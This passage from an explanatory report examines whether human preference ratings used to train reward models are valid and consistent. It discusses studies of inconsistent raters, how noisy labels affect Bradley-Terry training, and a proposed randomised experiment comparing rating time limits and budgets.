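Most vendor checks measure reliability (whether the same question gets the same answer again) rather than validity (whether the answer measures what the developer wanted to know). Raters who take "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant "useful for taking action", may pass every consistency check and still produce the wrong labels.

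Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish that judgements are valid before working on better ways to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or formed an opinion on the spot from the wording. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another dataset, a rater scored two equivalent requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 and 0 for harmfulness.

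Researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given the same response very different ratings. In 57% of them, they saw no basis for a real preference, and in 32% they thought the rater had formed a preference on the spot. These shares don't apply to ratings in general, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. The ratings were also scores out of 100, and people may be more consistent when they compare two responses side by side.

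A preference doesn't have to be stable to be useful. If someone chooses A in 75% of contexts, that is a measurable weak preference, and Bradley-Terry training can learn it. Random ratings of responses to a greeting may do little harm for the same reason, since they should average out to a small gap between responses when nobody cares which is better. Gao and colleagues' experiment supports this up to a point, because its small models improved even with very noisy labels.

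Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for weak preferences but object that it fails when answers shift in one direction with wording or order, which is the same problem as a shared shortcut. In their data, less consistent raters also judged content to be about 13 points less harmful on average, so the inconsistency did not simply cancel out. The lower ratings could still reflect a real difference in views. They leave open whether removing or down-weighting these raters would produce a better reward model.

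A developer could test some of this cheaply by rewording a few hundred items and swapping the order of their responses. To find out whether raters understand "helpful" as intended, the developer would need to interview them or have them explain their choices in writing.

### Links that remain untested

For each step between a contract and a model's behaviour, the table gives the closest evidence and the question it leaves open.

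| Step | What researchers have tested | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| From time limits to labels | How well people judge models within three or ten minutes | How a shorter limit changes the training labels for the same items |
| From labels to reward models | Mostly random flips | The errors of real raters under different pay and deadlines |
| From checking to reward models | Skywork's three levels of help for annotators | Whether extra help beats extra judgements at equal cost |
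| From reward models to language models | Small models on benchmarks | Whether cheaper human labels produce a worse commercial model |
| From language models to users | Short evaluations of individual answers | Effects on people who rely on the model for months |

A randomised experiment could connect the first four steps. A developer would have one group of raters judge 10,000 items in three minutes each and another judge the same items in ten minutes each. At $30 an hour, wages would come to $15,000 for the first group and $50,000 for the second. The developer would train a reward model on each set of labels, use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same language model, and ask experts to compare the copies' answers with no time limit. To test the budget tradeoff as well, the developer could spend $50,000 on a third group that judges 33,333 items in three minutes each.
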